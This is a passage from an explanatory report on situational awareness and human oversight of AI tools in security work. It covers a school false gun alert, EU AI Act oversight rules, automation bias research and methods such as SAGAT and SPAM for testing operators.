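The Baltimore Banner reported that police pointed guns at the student, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the crisp packet. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that a district spokesperson acknowledged the principal hadn't known about the cancellation.

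A metric for the model alone would have counted the incident as one false positive. The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert also called it a false positive and said the system had responded as designed. Precision would have dropped by the same small amount if the student had walked home undisturbed. If a test had produced enough errors of this kind, the district could have predicted how many alerts its staff would have to review, but not what would happen after the review.

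Testing the reviewers together with the software wouldn't have revealed the problem either. They looked at the image, saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, as they should have. The failure came 11 minutes later and involved the principal, whom that test would have left out. The district sends alerts and cancellations to administrators "for awareness purposes", and the principal could set off a police response through the school's officer. Under Endsley's definition of team SA, she needed to know whether the alert was still open, but she didn't know that it had been cancelled.

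The first officer had even worse information. He was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, although the software had flagged an object and the reviewers had already dismissed it. A test that followed the alert from the camera to the patrol car could have caught this. The tester would stage a false alert, let the reviewers cancel it, and then ask the principal and the officer what they believed was happening at the school.

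The district's account doesn't explain why the principal didn't know about the cancellation. It may not have reached her, or she may have overlooked or misread it. These problems need different fixes, and the district chose annual retraining and reminders about procedure. Training may be the right fix, but Hawley found that the Army habitually dismissed human problems with Patriot as training issues to fix later, and then rarely fixed them. Repeating the staged alert after the training would show whether the training had worked.

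One incident isn't enough to show whether the software makes the schools safer. The district and police say it has helped to prevent harm on other occasions, but the district's statement gives no details of these and no figure for how often the software is right.

### Human oversight in European law

In the European Union, people who oversee certain AI systems will soon have a legal claim to a system they can understand. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, and one of these is human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the relevant provision, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

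- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of their own tendency to automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output, or stop the system.

The article's requirements partly overlap with situational awareness, since an operator who doesn't realise that a radar feed has failed cannot monitor the classifier properly. But they concern her understanding of the AI and its output, and she could satisfy them all without knowing that the boat on her screen had met a freighter.

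The Act covers much security work, but not all of it. Its list of high-risk uses has one heading for law enforcement and another for migration, asylum and border control. The law-enforcement entries, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, include tools that assess a person's risk of offending or evaluate the reliability of evidence. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* lists four high-risk uses under the other heading. A system is therefore not high-risk merely because a border agency owns it. A system that identifies people at a border would more likely count as high-risk than a classifier that only sorts vessel tracks.

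For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera, Article 14 also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so the exception covers many of the places where the check would matter most.

Article 2 of the Act excludes systems intended exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act would not cover a European Patriot missile system. It probably would cover a coastal surveillance system that a navy shares with civilian border guards, since that system's purpose isn't exclusively military.

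None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set them to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including those in policing and border control. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The legislators cited delays in preparing the technical standards that providers need to comply.

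Those standards matter because Article 14 doesn't specify how to prove that oversight is effective, and it sets no test or passing score. A provider could read it as requiring experiments with operators, or as requiring only a training course and a stop button.

### Are operator tests worth the cost?

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the drawbacks of testing human oversight with checklists and with experiments. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that the overseer has had training and that there is a stop button, but not that anyone would press the button when needed. An experiment can test this by having overseers monitor the system for a while and recording whether they detect and override its errors. But it requires specialists, its results may not carry over to another setting, and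 one study is often too few. It's also unclear whether to repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff.

Including operators in tests has other drawbacks. Operators differ from one another, get tired and remember earlier scenarios, so their results are hard to repeat. A badly prepared test can also waste all the money spent on it. Hawley warns of "hollow" tests, a US Government Accountability Office term for tests that are carried out without anyone learning anything about the system. If the crews haven't mastered the equipment, the tester can't tell whether a poor result reflects the design or the crews' lack of practice. Before the 2006 Patriot test, soldiers completed their training events without reaching the required standard.

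Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an empirical test only if the result isn't clear enough. This would save money, but it wouldn't have caught either of the failures above. At Kenwood, trained staff reviewed the alert and had the power to cancel it. The Patriot crew were fully trained by the Army's standards and followed their rules of engagement. Both would probably have clearly passed the checklist, as dangerous cases often do, so no empirical test would have followed.

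It would be better to require tests with operators when the case for using the system depends on a person catching its mistakes. If an airport searches every bag that sets off an alarm, it has little need to study how screeners judge alarms, though it should still find out how many threats they spot when there is no alarm. If a coastguard accepts 200 false alerts a week because it expects the operator to weed them out, it should test whether she does before relying on her. It should test again when a change to the display, her duties or the number of alerts gives reason to think the old result no longer holds. Routine updates to the model can be tested on recordings alone.

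Poor repeatability is a reason to design operator tests more carefully. Several crews can work through the same scripted events, with new versions for anyone who has seen them before. Such designs already exist, for example in the European border-surveillance project EURMARS and in defence test guidance. Some of the variation between operators is also useful information, because different people will staff the control room on different nights.

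Including the operator can add little cost where an agency already tests with its own staff. The Army ran operational tests of Patriot with soldiers at the controls long before 2003. It could have added friendly aircraft that the software mislabelled as missiles, and counted how many the crews shot down.

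## How does AI assistance change what the operator knows?

Operators with a classifier look at different parts of the screen from operators who have only raw radar, and the two groups come to know different things about the sea. The classifier picks up contacts that a tired person would miss, but people tend to understand less of a situation when something else has worked it out for them. An operator who uses a classifier also has to keep track of the classifier itself.

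### Out of the loop

People who only monitor an automated process lose awareness of it and become less ready to intervene. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and they studied it long before machine learning reached control rooms. In an experiment published in 1995, participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. The researchers varied how much control participants kept, then made the system fail. Comprehension fell under full automation, and the loss depended heavily on how much control participants had kept. Those with low situational awareness took longer to make decisions on their own after the failure.

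In the invented control room, an operator with the same problem might still be able to point to the small boat on the chart, but she would be slower to say what it was doing there.

In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley gives several reasons why monitoring erodes awareness. People watch less carefully when they trust the automation. Automation also changes the feedback they get, as when a pilot no longer feels the controls move. And people understand something better when they work it out themselves than when they are given the answer. Their skills also fade, which makes it harder to take over even when they have noticed the problem.

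Endsley illustrates this with the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew had accepted a change of runway and wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their map marked "R". They entered "R" into the flight computer, whose database used that letter for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. The aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice, then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened. They turned back towards their course but kept descending until the ground-proximity warning sounded. According to Endsley, they were aware of their altitude but gave no sign of knowing how close they were to the terrain.

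The flight computer clearly displayed the programmed route but not the height of the terrain. The crew concentrated on getting back to their route when they should have been climbing. Endsley distinguishes local situational awareness, which serves one goal, from global situational awareness, which a person needs in order to notice that a different goal has become more urgent. A classifier's alerts could similarly lead a coastal operator to concentrate on clearing them while a ferry drifts towards the rocks.

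Automation can also lower awareness while performance improves. In a simulation at a US Federal Aviation Administration laboratory, professional air traffic controllers worked with different amounts of automation. With more automation, the controllers who handled flight data looked less at the radar and more at the decision-support tool, and SA scores fell. When expert observers saw a difference in performance between levels of automation, they rated the controllers higher at the higher level. A tester who relied only on the observers' ratings would have missed the drop in SA.

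Operators may lose less awareness to automation if they stay involved in the decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which 12 professional pilots flew a simulated targeting task. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. With full automation, the computer did everything. The pilots tracked better with either kind of automation than without, but they responded faster to a separate monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. Response time is only an indirect sign of awareness, and the sample was small.

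### How much automation is too much?

If automation both helps and harms, an agency needs to know how much of it to use. Researchers often describe the amount as the degree of automation, which depends on the stage of the work that the software takes over and on how much of that stage it does. In the control room, software could:

1. gather information, by pulling radar contacts and ship signals onto one chart;
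2. analyse it, by marking a vessel as suspicious;
3. choose an action, by recommending that the patrol boat go out;
4. carry out the action, by sending the order itself.

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of them reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. Without ties,

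τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the one with more automation had the higher score, and D is the number in which it had the lower score. An experiment in which SA fell at each of three increasing degrees of automation would have a τ of −1. The table gives the averages.

| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
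| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped operators while it worked but hurt them once it failed. Its effect on situational awareness varied more than the average suggests, with a fall in five experiments, a rise in two and no effect in four. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which had 30 people work at various levels of automation, reported one of the two rises.

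The best-known conclusion from the meta-analysis is that the danger grows sharply when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that included this step, the average τ for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but the published results for individual experiments suggest that this figure comes from just two of them. Only three of these experiments assessed SA, and one found a loss. So there is some reason to let the classifier mark vessels and leave the decision about the patrol boat to the operator, but there is little direct evidence that this protects her awareness.

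For the SA average, the researchers combined direct measures of awareness with errors from which they inferred a lack of it, such as following wrong advice. It is therefore hard to say whether low awareness caused the errors, since in some experiments the errors were the evidence for low awareness. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and most of the others used students.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict what will happen in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from the interaction of many parts. In a coastal control room, those parts include several staff, telephones, the weather and a patrol crew. A colleague might notice what the operator has missed, or distract her at a critical moment. The meta-analysis is still a good reason to test what operators know when the software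 fails, because it shows that results from normal running are not a reliable guide to what they know then.

Ranking systems by their degree of automation also hides some details of their design. Endsley reports that, in research on ten levels of automation, people were slowest to recover from a failure when they had been able to queue tasks in advance. They had made the decisions themselves, but some time before the computer acted on them. An operator who plans the patrol boat's whole night at the start of her shift could fall out of the loop in the same way, even though a timetable involves little automation.

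### Following the advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or rely on the lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) stress in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people may do this even when other information contradicts the system. Automation bias overlaps with the out-of-the-loop problem, but an operator can have one without the other. For example, an operator with good situational awareness may see a boat leave a freighter, understand what that probably means, and still let the matter drop because the classifier marked the track as routine.

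*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting, a survey of about 9,000 adults. Roughly 1,000 came from each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly obscured.

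In each of these ten rounds, participants first gave an answer. In most, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The researchers also randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

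Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. They switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was described as fully tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing. They deferred to the AI about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Each extra correct answer during practice lowered the rate of deferring by about one percentage point.

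Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in what people already knew about AI. They expected people with no background to distrust it, people with a little to overrate it, and people with a lot to strike a balance. The estimated chance of switching to follow the AI rose and fell roughly as they predicted:

| Background in AI | Lowest | Peak | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about it) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
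| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, or using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

If this holds for operators, a short introduction to AI could make them more likely to defer to it. The estimates in the right-hand column, for people who know a lot about AI, are uncertain because they depend on a small minority of respondents and on the shape of the fitted curve. Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index with a maximum of 1, and only 25 of the 9,016 got both quiz questions fully right.

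A bigger difficulty is that the study's main measure counts all switches alike, including those where good advice led someone to correct a wrong answer, so it doesn't measure bias alone. Right and wrong advice appear to have been equally common, in which case the adviser would have disagreed with a participant in about half the rounds. A switching rate of 23% then means that participants gave way in up to 46% of disagreements. Deferring gained them nothing on average because the advice was no better than chance, but they had no way to know that. Deferring was reasonable for many of them, since they had got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than by guessing.

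The survey also differed from most security work in that participants formed an opinion before they saw the advice. A coastal operator usually sees the alert first and may never form a view of her own. The survey couldn't measure whether people defer to a system that raises no alert either, because any advice participants received named a side. In the airport studies, professionals overruled many correct alarms and may also have relied too much on the absence of one, so a general tendency to "trust the machine" doesn't describe them well. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior staff who identify aircraft. That seems doubtful for trained staff, who would do better than chance without help and know how their equipment tends to perform.

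The survey results don't show what participants understood about the aircraft, so it is unclear whether they deferred because they lacked awareness or despite having it.

### What the software can add

So far the software has mostly reduced what the operator knows, but it can also add a great deal at the level of perception, because a person can look at only one thing at a time. Suppose the operator has sixty contacts and needs 90 seconds to match each one across the radar, the ship signals and the coastal cameras. A full round takes her an hour and a half. If software combines the three sources and she needs only 10 seconds per contact, a round takes ten minutes. Her knowledge of any boat is then at most ten minutes old, which matters when a boat can reach the shore in forty minutes.

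Fusing sources can introduce new errors. When the small boat lay alongside the freighter, software might have merged the two radar contacts into one track. The fused chart would then not have shown the meeting, which was the best clue to what the boat was doing. An operator matching the sources by hand would have been slow, but she might have noticed the meeting.

The effect on awareness depends on how people use the time saved. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews research on cars that control their own speed and cars that also steer. Drivers who were motivated or instructed to look for things on the road could become more aware of it than in manual driving. When drivers turned to other tasks, their awareness got worse. If a control room introduces a classifier but also gives the operator a second stretch of coast to watch, the added work takes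 up the time the classifier saves.

For comprehension, the usual proposal is transparency, meaning that the display gives the operator some insight into how the software reached its output. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory worked this out in the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which applies Endsley's levels to the software. At level 1 the display gives the software's goals, current status and proposed action. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind the proposal, and level 3 adds what the software predicts and how uncertain the prediction is. For the small boat, an alert might say:

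- at level 1, that the classifier marks this track as suspicious and proposes a patrol;
- at level 2, that the track met a freighter for 14 minutes and transmits no signal;
- at level 3, that the boat will probably land in 35 to 50 minutes, and that one radar station's data are missing.

The level 2 message helps the operator understand both the boat and the classifier. If she knows that the "freighter" is a supply ship that local boats visit every week, the message gives her a reason to reject the alert, which a mark alone would not have done.

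In 2024, Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed experiments on transparency and found generally promising effects on SA and performance, without a general rise in workload. But transparency doesn't always help. In the phishing experiment described earlier, seeing the features behind a verdict helped people mainly on the e-mails that the model got wrong, and in the dot experiments, showing a number for the strength of the aid's evidence made no difference. An operator can use such a number to judge how far to trust the output, but it doesn't give her anything to check against what she observes at sea.

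Explanations also take time to read. At 209 alerts a week, 30 extra seconds of reading per alert adds up to about an hour and three quarters, nearly all of it on false alarms. If the explanation let the operator dismiss a false alarm in two minutes instead of three, she would save more than three hours. These figures are invented, and for a crew with less than a minute to decide, explanations could easily take more time than they save. That crew might be better off reading one line on what the software has ruled out and learning the rest in training.

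### Keeping track of the AI

The AI is part of the situation the operator has to understand. For research on operators' awareness of the AI, the National Academies include not only its status and performance but also its assignments and goals, the validity of its underlying data, its level of confidence, and what it will do next.

| What she has to know | In the control room |
|---|---|
| What the AI is doing | It is checking every track south of the cape and has stopped checking those to the north |
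| What data it has | One radar station has sent nothing since 01:40 |
| How reliable it is here and now | It misses many small wooden boats in a heavy swell, and there is a heavy swell tonight |
| What it will do next | It will drop the boat's track if it gets no radar return for another two minutes |

Some of this is lasting knowledge. The National Academies distinguish a mental model, which is fairly stable, from a model of the present situation, which needs constant updating. The operator can learn in a classroom that the classifier does badly with wooden boats in a swell, and this belongs in her mental model. She has to notice during the shift that the swell has been rising since midnight, which is part of SA.

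An average score is a poor substitute for this knowledge. Take the classifier's recall of 90%, and suppose that the sea is calm for four suspicious vessels out of five. Recall could then be 97% in a calm sea and only 62% in a swell:

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%

The classifier misses 3% of suspicious vessels in calm weather and 38% in a swell. If such vessels are equally common in both conditions and the false-positive rate stays the same, a track without an alert is nearly 13 times as likely to be suspicious in a swell as in calm weather. An operator who has memorised "90%" will interpret the absence of an alert the same way in both conditions.

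Operators most need to predict what the software will do when it acts on its own. In a talk, Endsley quotes pilots saying of cockpit automation, "What is it doing now?", "Why is it doing that?" and "Well I've never seen that before!" These remarks correspond quite closely to failures of perception, comprehension and prior experience. Endsley blames complexity, displays that don't make mode changes obvious, and training that skips rare conditions.

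More capable software may make the problem worse. In 2023 Endsley described several "ironies of artificial intelligence", following Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. Endsley argues that AI is still not intelligent enough for many of the jobs people give it, so somebody has to compensate for its failures. But the more capable and adaptive the AI becomes, the harder it is for that person to understand it, see its limits and biases, and step in. She adds that natural-sounding language makes it harder to judge whether the AI deserves trust. The argument is persuasive for software that changes after installation, because an operator's experience of it goes out of date. It is weaker if more capable software also reports its uncertainty more clearly, which depends on design and can be settled by experiments.

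*A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) compares Endsley's account with a rival theory, distributed situation awareness, which Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed in 2006. In that theory, both people and machines can hold awareness, and it doesn't matter which of them has a piece of information as long as it reaches whoever needs it in time. A pilot, for example, can land safely without knowing the calculations behind the wing flaps. By the same reasoning, the coastal operator wouldn't need to know that a radar feed had failed if the software reliably warned her whenever the failure affected a decision.

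The theory is useful because it gives testers a reason not to require operators to know everything. But it depends heavily on information reaching people in time. At Kenwood High School, the system held the information that the reviewers had cancelled the alert, but the principal acted without it.

### Language-model assistants and agents

A language model can turn sensor reports and manuals into a paragraph of plain prose. An operator has to interpret a radar display herself, whereas the paragraph already includes an interpretation. That may help a newcomer a great deal, but Endsley blames this kind of passively received information for the loss of awareness. The prose also reads smoothly even when the data behind it are incomplete. Few studies have measured how these assistants affect SA, and much of the recent work proposes designs or measures something else.

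Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe an assistant for Brazilian Air Force analysts who identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance images. It runs offline, finds relevant passages in technical manuals and cites them in its answers. Four trained analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test using only the manual. They scored 8 out of 10 on average and took 26.5 minutes, while the assistant scored the same in 7.1 minutes. The analysts also wrote a target report by hand and rated the mental demand at 6 out of 7.

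No analyst used the assistant in this pilot, which Dantas and colleagues present as a baseline for a later comparison of people with and without its help. Even as a test of the model, ten questions are too few to estimate accuracy precisely, since a score of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. For the later trial, they discuss questionnaires on workload, ease of use, trust and willingness to adopt the tool, none of which measure whether an analyst identifies the radar correctly.

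The design shows what an operator would need to know about such an assistant. For each question, the software selects 20 candidate passages and gives the language model no more than five, which is a few pages from manuals that can run to hundreds. The analyst can use the references to check those passages, but she can't tell from them whether a passage the software left out would have changed the answer. The assistant also changes its behaviour in response to criticism. When a tester complained that a description lacked structure, the software turned the complaint into a rule and applied it to later answers. A rule about numbered lists is harmless, but if a colleague on the previous shift had told the assistant to leave out unlikely matches, the next analyst would need to know.

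Such tools are an obvious fit for security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for cyberattacks and have too much to read. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. The paper proposes five levels of autonomy, from manual work to full automation, and matches each level to a role for the analyst and to the trust the task requires. Routine tasks could then run with little supervision, while a person would stay closely involved in critical ones.

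Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with a language-model assistant in a simulated centre, and report less alert fatigue, better coordination and better-calibrated trust. They don't claim better awareness. An analyst's trust can easily be well calibrated while their awareness is poor. For example, an analyst may have learned, correctly, that the assistant's summaries are right 95% of the time, but not know that tonight's summary omits a server whose logs have stopped arriving. Mohsin and colleagues describe missing logs as one of the problems in these centres, since the gaps can hide an intruder's movement from one machine to another.

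When agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) do the work, the operator may not be able to follow it at all. The National Academies use the term "on-the-loop" for supervising operations that are too fast, or involve too much data, for a person to manage directly. The supervisor can switch the automation off or change its later behavior, but they don't expect her to catch an error before it happens. To intervene, she needs to know less about each alert and more about the agent's assignment: which machines it may disconnect, which it has already disconnected, and whether the next one on its list runs an essential service, such as a hospital's telephones.

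## How do probe questions measure awareness?

Researchers have produced at least 38 tools for measuring situational awareness (SA). Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, found them in 14 systematic reviews that together cover at least 477 studies. Some of the tools depend on a person's judgement and others on data that anyone can check. Some go straight to what the operator knows, while others record something from which a tester can infer it. Together, these two distinctions give four classes:

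| | What the operator knows | Signs of what she knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement** | Self-ratings: she rates her own awareness | Observer ratings: an expert rates her behaviour |
| **Checkable data** | Probes: she answers questions about the situation | Physiological measures: eye movements, heart rate, brain activity |

Moens and colleagues recommend probes, and the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in particular, as current best practice. In SAGAT, the tester freezes a simulation, blanks the displays and asks the operator about the situation. But SAGAT is unsuitable where work can't be interrupted, and a trainer who wants to improve an operator's habits may learn more from an observer's ratings. The evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from two reviews by Endsley, who invented it, though they cover more than 200 studies by many researchers.

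Much of the research comes from outside security work. Researchers have used 26 of the 38 tools with healthcare staff, nine with pilots and six with drivers. In an older review, *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon and colleagues cited the Patriot shooting of the Tornado as a reason to measure awareness accurately, and concluded that no valid and reliable technique for military command and control had yet emerged.

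### Deciding what to ask

Because SA depends on the operator's goals, testers use goal-directed task analysis to find out what she needs to know. As *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* describes it, they interview experts in the job, work down from the operator's goals to the decisions she has to make, and list the information that each decision requires at each of Endsley's three levels. One branch of the analysis for the invented control room might look like this:

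- **Goal:** prevent illegal landings.
- **Decision:** send the patrol boat now, or keep watching?
- **Perception:** the position, course and speed of each contact, and where the patrol boat is.
- **Comprehension:** whether a contact is behaving like the fishing boats that usually leave at this hour.
- **Projection:** when the contact will reach the shore, and whether the patrol boat can get there first.

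The analysis takes a lot of time, and Moens and colleagues report that the published instructions for it remain largely conceptual and leave room for ambiguity. Two teams could interview the same coastguards and write different probes. Testers choose the questions by judgement, even though they can score the answers objectively.

A new AI tool makes the interviews less useful, because experienced operators can only describe what they have needed so far. Operators who have never worked a night shift with the classifier, for example, won't think to mention that they need to know which radar stations are feeding it. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, offer a framework that can help identify such needs. Like the Army Research Laboratory's transparency model, it applies Endsley's three levels to the AI,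 covering what it is doing, why, and what it will do next or in other circumstances. They devised it for designing and evaluating explanations of AI behaviour, but a tester can also use it as a checklist for probes, and then ask the developers for the facts.

Suppose the tester stops the simulation at 02:15, five minutes after the small boat was 12 nautical miles out. Six probes for that moment could be:

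| Level | Probe | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | On this blank chart, where is the nearest vessel that transmits no identification signal? | 10.5 nautical miles from shore, give or take one |
| Perception | Where is the patrol boat? | In harbour |
| Comprehension | Which vessel most needs checking? | The small boat that met the freighter |
| Comprehension (AI) | In which sector, if any, does a lack of alerts tell you least? | The north, where a radar station has failed |
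| Projection | How soon could a vessel with no signal reach the shore? | In 35 minutes, give or take five |
| Projection (AI) | Which track will the classifier drop next if the radar doesn't pick it up again? | The small boat's |

The simulator's log supplies most of these answers. Experts who know the whole script have to agree beforehand on which vessel most needs checking, because that is a matter of judgement. The tolerances depend on the decision the operator faces. The patrol boat needs 30 minutes, so at 02:15 she has five minutes left to send it. If she thought the approaching boat was 45 minutes from land, she would believe she had 15 minutes.

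The words "if any" in the fourth probe keep it from revealing that a station has failed. The tester should also ask it in scenarios where every station is working.

Probes need testing as well. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)* (Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues, 2018), a senior fire officer wrote 42 true-or-false statements about a simulated factory fire and noted the possible consequences of a wrong answer to each. One statement was that the factory had an asbestos roof. A firefighter who got this wrong might expose colleagues to asbestos or rule out a tactic that would have worked. Two serving firefighters rated the importance of each statement, and 35 firefighters then worked through the simulation and marked the statements true or false.

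Most statements gave a useful spread of scores, but only about 10% of the firefighters correctly judged the statement that there was "only a small amount of storage". Guessing would have produced about 50%, so the wording was probably the problem, since people differ over what counts as small. The researchers dropped this statement, along with four on which the two raters disagreed and six that the raters considered unimportant, which left 31. To avoid similar ambiguity, a coastal tester should ask whether the boat is travelling at more than 15 knots rather than whether it is moving fast.

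### Freezing the simulation

Moens and colleagues collect the published advice on how to run SAGAT. A test of the coastal operator would go like this:

1. She practises in three to five training runs, so that the freezes don't confuse her.
2. The scenario starts. The tester has chosen the freeze times at random, with none in the first three minutes and three to six minutes between them. There are at least two or three freezes in each scenario.
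3. At each freeze the simulation stops and every display goes blank.
4. She answers 10 to 15 probes covering all three levels. The freeze should last no more than two minutes, which gives her 8 to 12 seconds per probe.
5. The simulation resumes from the moment at which it stopped.
6. The tester compares her answers with the true state of the simulation at the moment of the freeze.

The tester freezes the scenario at unpredictable times so that the operator cannot memorise what the displays show just beforehand. The displays are blank during each freeze so that she cannot read the answers off them. The tester asks probe questions during the scenario because a single set at the end would reveal only what she knew at that point.

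The recommended spacing is awkward for a coastal watch. The first and last of three freezes would be only 6 to 12 minutes apart, but the small boat takes 40 minutes to reach the shore. To follow its whole approach, a tester would have to spread the freezes out. Moens and colleagues ask anyone who departs from the protocol to document the change and assess how it affects the results. They also want researchers to publish their probes, because readers need them to judge what a score means.

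Freezes also can't be used in most live tests. Green and colleagues note that freezes spoil the realism an operational test is meant to have. They suggest adding a separate session in a simulator, or an exercise of less than a day with some of the participants, in which the tester can pause events and knows the ground truth throughout.

### Why the levels must stay separate

Suppose 12 operators work through the scenario without the classifier and 12 others work through it with the classifier. The tester asks both groups the same probes about vessels and scores the probes about the AI separately, since the first group has no AI to know about. The invented results are:

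| Correct answers | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 70% | 90% |
| Comprehension | 70% | 60% |
| Projection | 60% | 50% |
| **Mean** | **66.7%** | **66.7%** |

The classifier made no difference to the operators' awareness as measured by the mean score. The separate scores suggest that the operators noticed more vessels with it but understood less about them and predicted their movements less accurately. This would fit the research on automation, in which people understand less of what a machine has worked out for them. An agency that saw only the mean might conclude that the display was harmless. If it saw the scores for all three levels, it could ask the designers to show why the classifier had marked a track, for example by displaying the meeting with the freighter.

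A tester with too few answers needs more operators or more scenarios, because averaging across levels would only cancel the losses against the gain. If each operator answers five vessel probes per level at a freeze, each percentage in the table is based on 60 answers. The 20-point gain in perception is then unlikely to be due to chance, but each ten-point loss has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, even if we treat every answer as independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point loss, the tester would need between 350 and 400 answers per level from each group.

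The average score for a single level can also hide differences between probes. Suppose 80% of the operators with the classifier know which vessel most needs checking, but only 40% realise that a lack of alerts from the north means little. Their average on these two comprehension probes is 60%. The designers have little to worry about on the vessel probe, but the low score on the AI probe suggests that they should make a failed radar station much more obvious.

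Scoring each probe separately raises the risk of finding a difference that is due to chance. If a tester compares the two groups on 15 independent probes and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive on each, the chance of at least one false positive is about 54%. The tester should therefore decide before the test which probes matter most, and use the next test to check any surprising results on the others.

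### Asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) can be used in work that can't be paused, such as a coastguard's, because the task keeps running and the displays stay on. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when she has a moment, and answers. The tester records how long she took to accept the question, which indicates how busy she was, and how long she then took to answer it correctly, which indicates her awareness. An operator who knows the answer, or knows exactly where to look, should reply faster than one who has to search.

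The time an operator takes to accept a question has to be kept separate from the time taken to answer it, because the first indicates workload and the second indicates awareness. Suppose one operator accepts a question after 20 seconds and answers it in 4, while another accepts after 4 seconds and answers in 20. Both take 24 seconds in total, but the first is busy and well informed, while the second has time to spare and has lost track of the situation.

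Operators get credit for knowing where to find information under SPAM, but not under SAGAT. An operator who doesn't know which radar stations are working, but can find out from the status panel in three seconds, would fail a SAGAT probe but do well on the same question in SPAM. SPAM seems the fairer measure if she has five minutes to decide about a patrol boat, because a three-second glance uses little of that time. But she checked the panel because a tester asked. On an ordinary night nobody would ask, and she might not discover until morning that a station had failed. SPAM is therefore likely to overestimate awareness of things that an operator could easily look up but has no reason to check.

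The question may also make the operator aware of what she had missed, changing the awareness it was meant to measure. Once she looks at the panel and learns of the failed station, she will treat the northern sector differently for the rest of the test.

Moens and colleagues summarise Endsley's other objections. In some studies, SPAM scores were correlated with workload, so a slow answer might mean only that the operator was busy. Operators can also put off a question until things are calmer. If the tester asks at 02:15, while the coastal operator is deciding about the patrol boat, she may not accept the question until 02:22, when the boat has left harbour. Her answer then shows what she knew at 02:22, not what she knew while making the decision. Endsley also suspects that SPAM partly measures memory, because some of its questions are about past events, but Moens and colleagues note that she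 offers no empirical evidence for this.

### True or false?

With open questions, it is hard to tell an operator who knows what is happening from one who readily believes whatever seems plausible. Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA), which Edgar and colleagues developed, separates the two by having the operator judge a series of statements as true or false. Usually about half of the statements are false. The tester can present the statements while the task is paused, while it is running, or after it ends, though the operator has to remember more if they come at the end.

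The scoring uses signal detection theory, with true statements as the signal. The operator scores a hit if she accepts a true statement and a false alarm if she accepts a false one. Her d′, which is again z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), measures how well she tells true from false. A common measure of her bias is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

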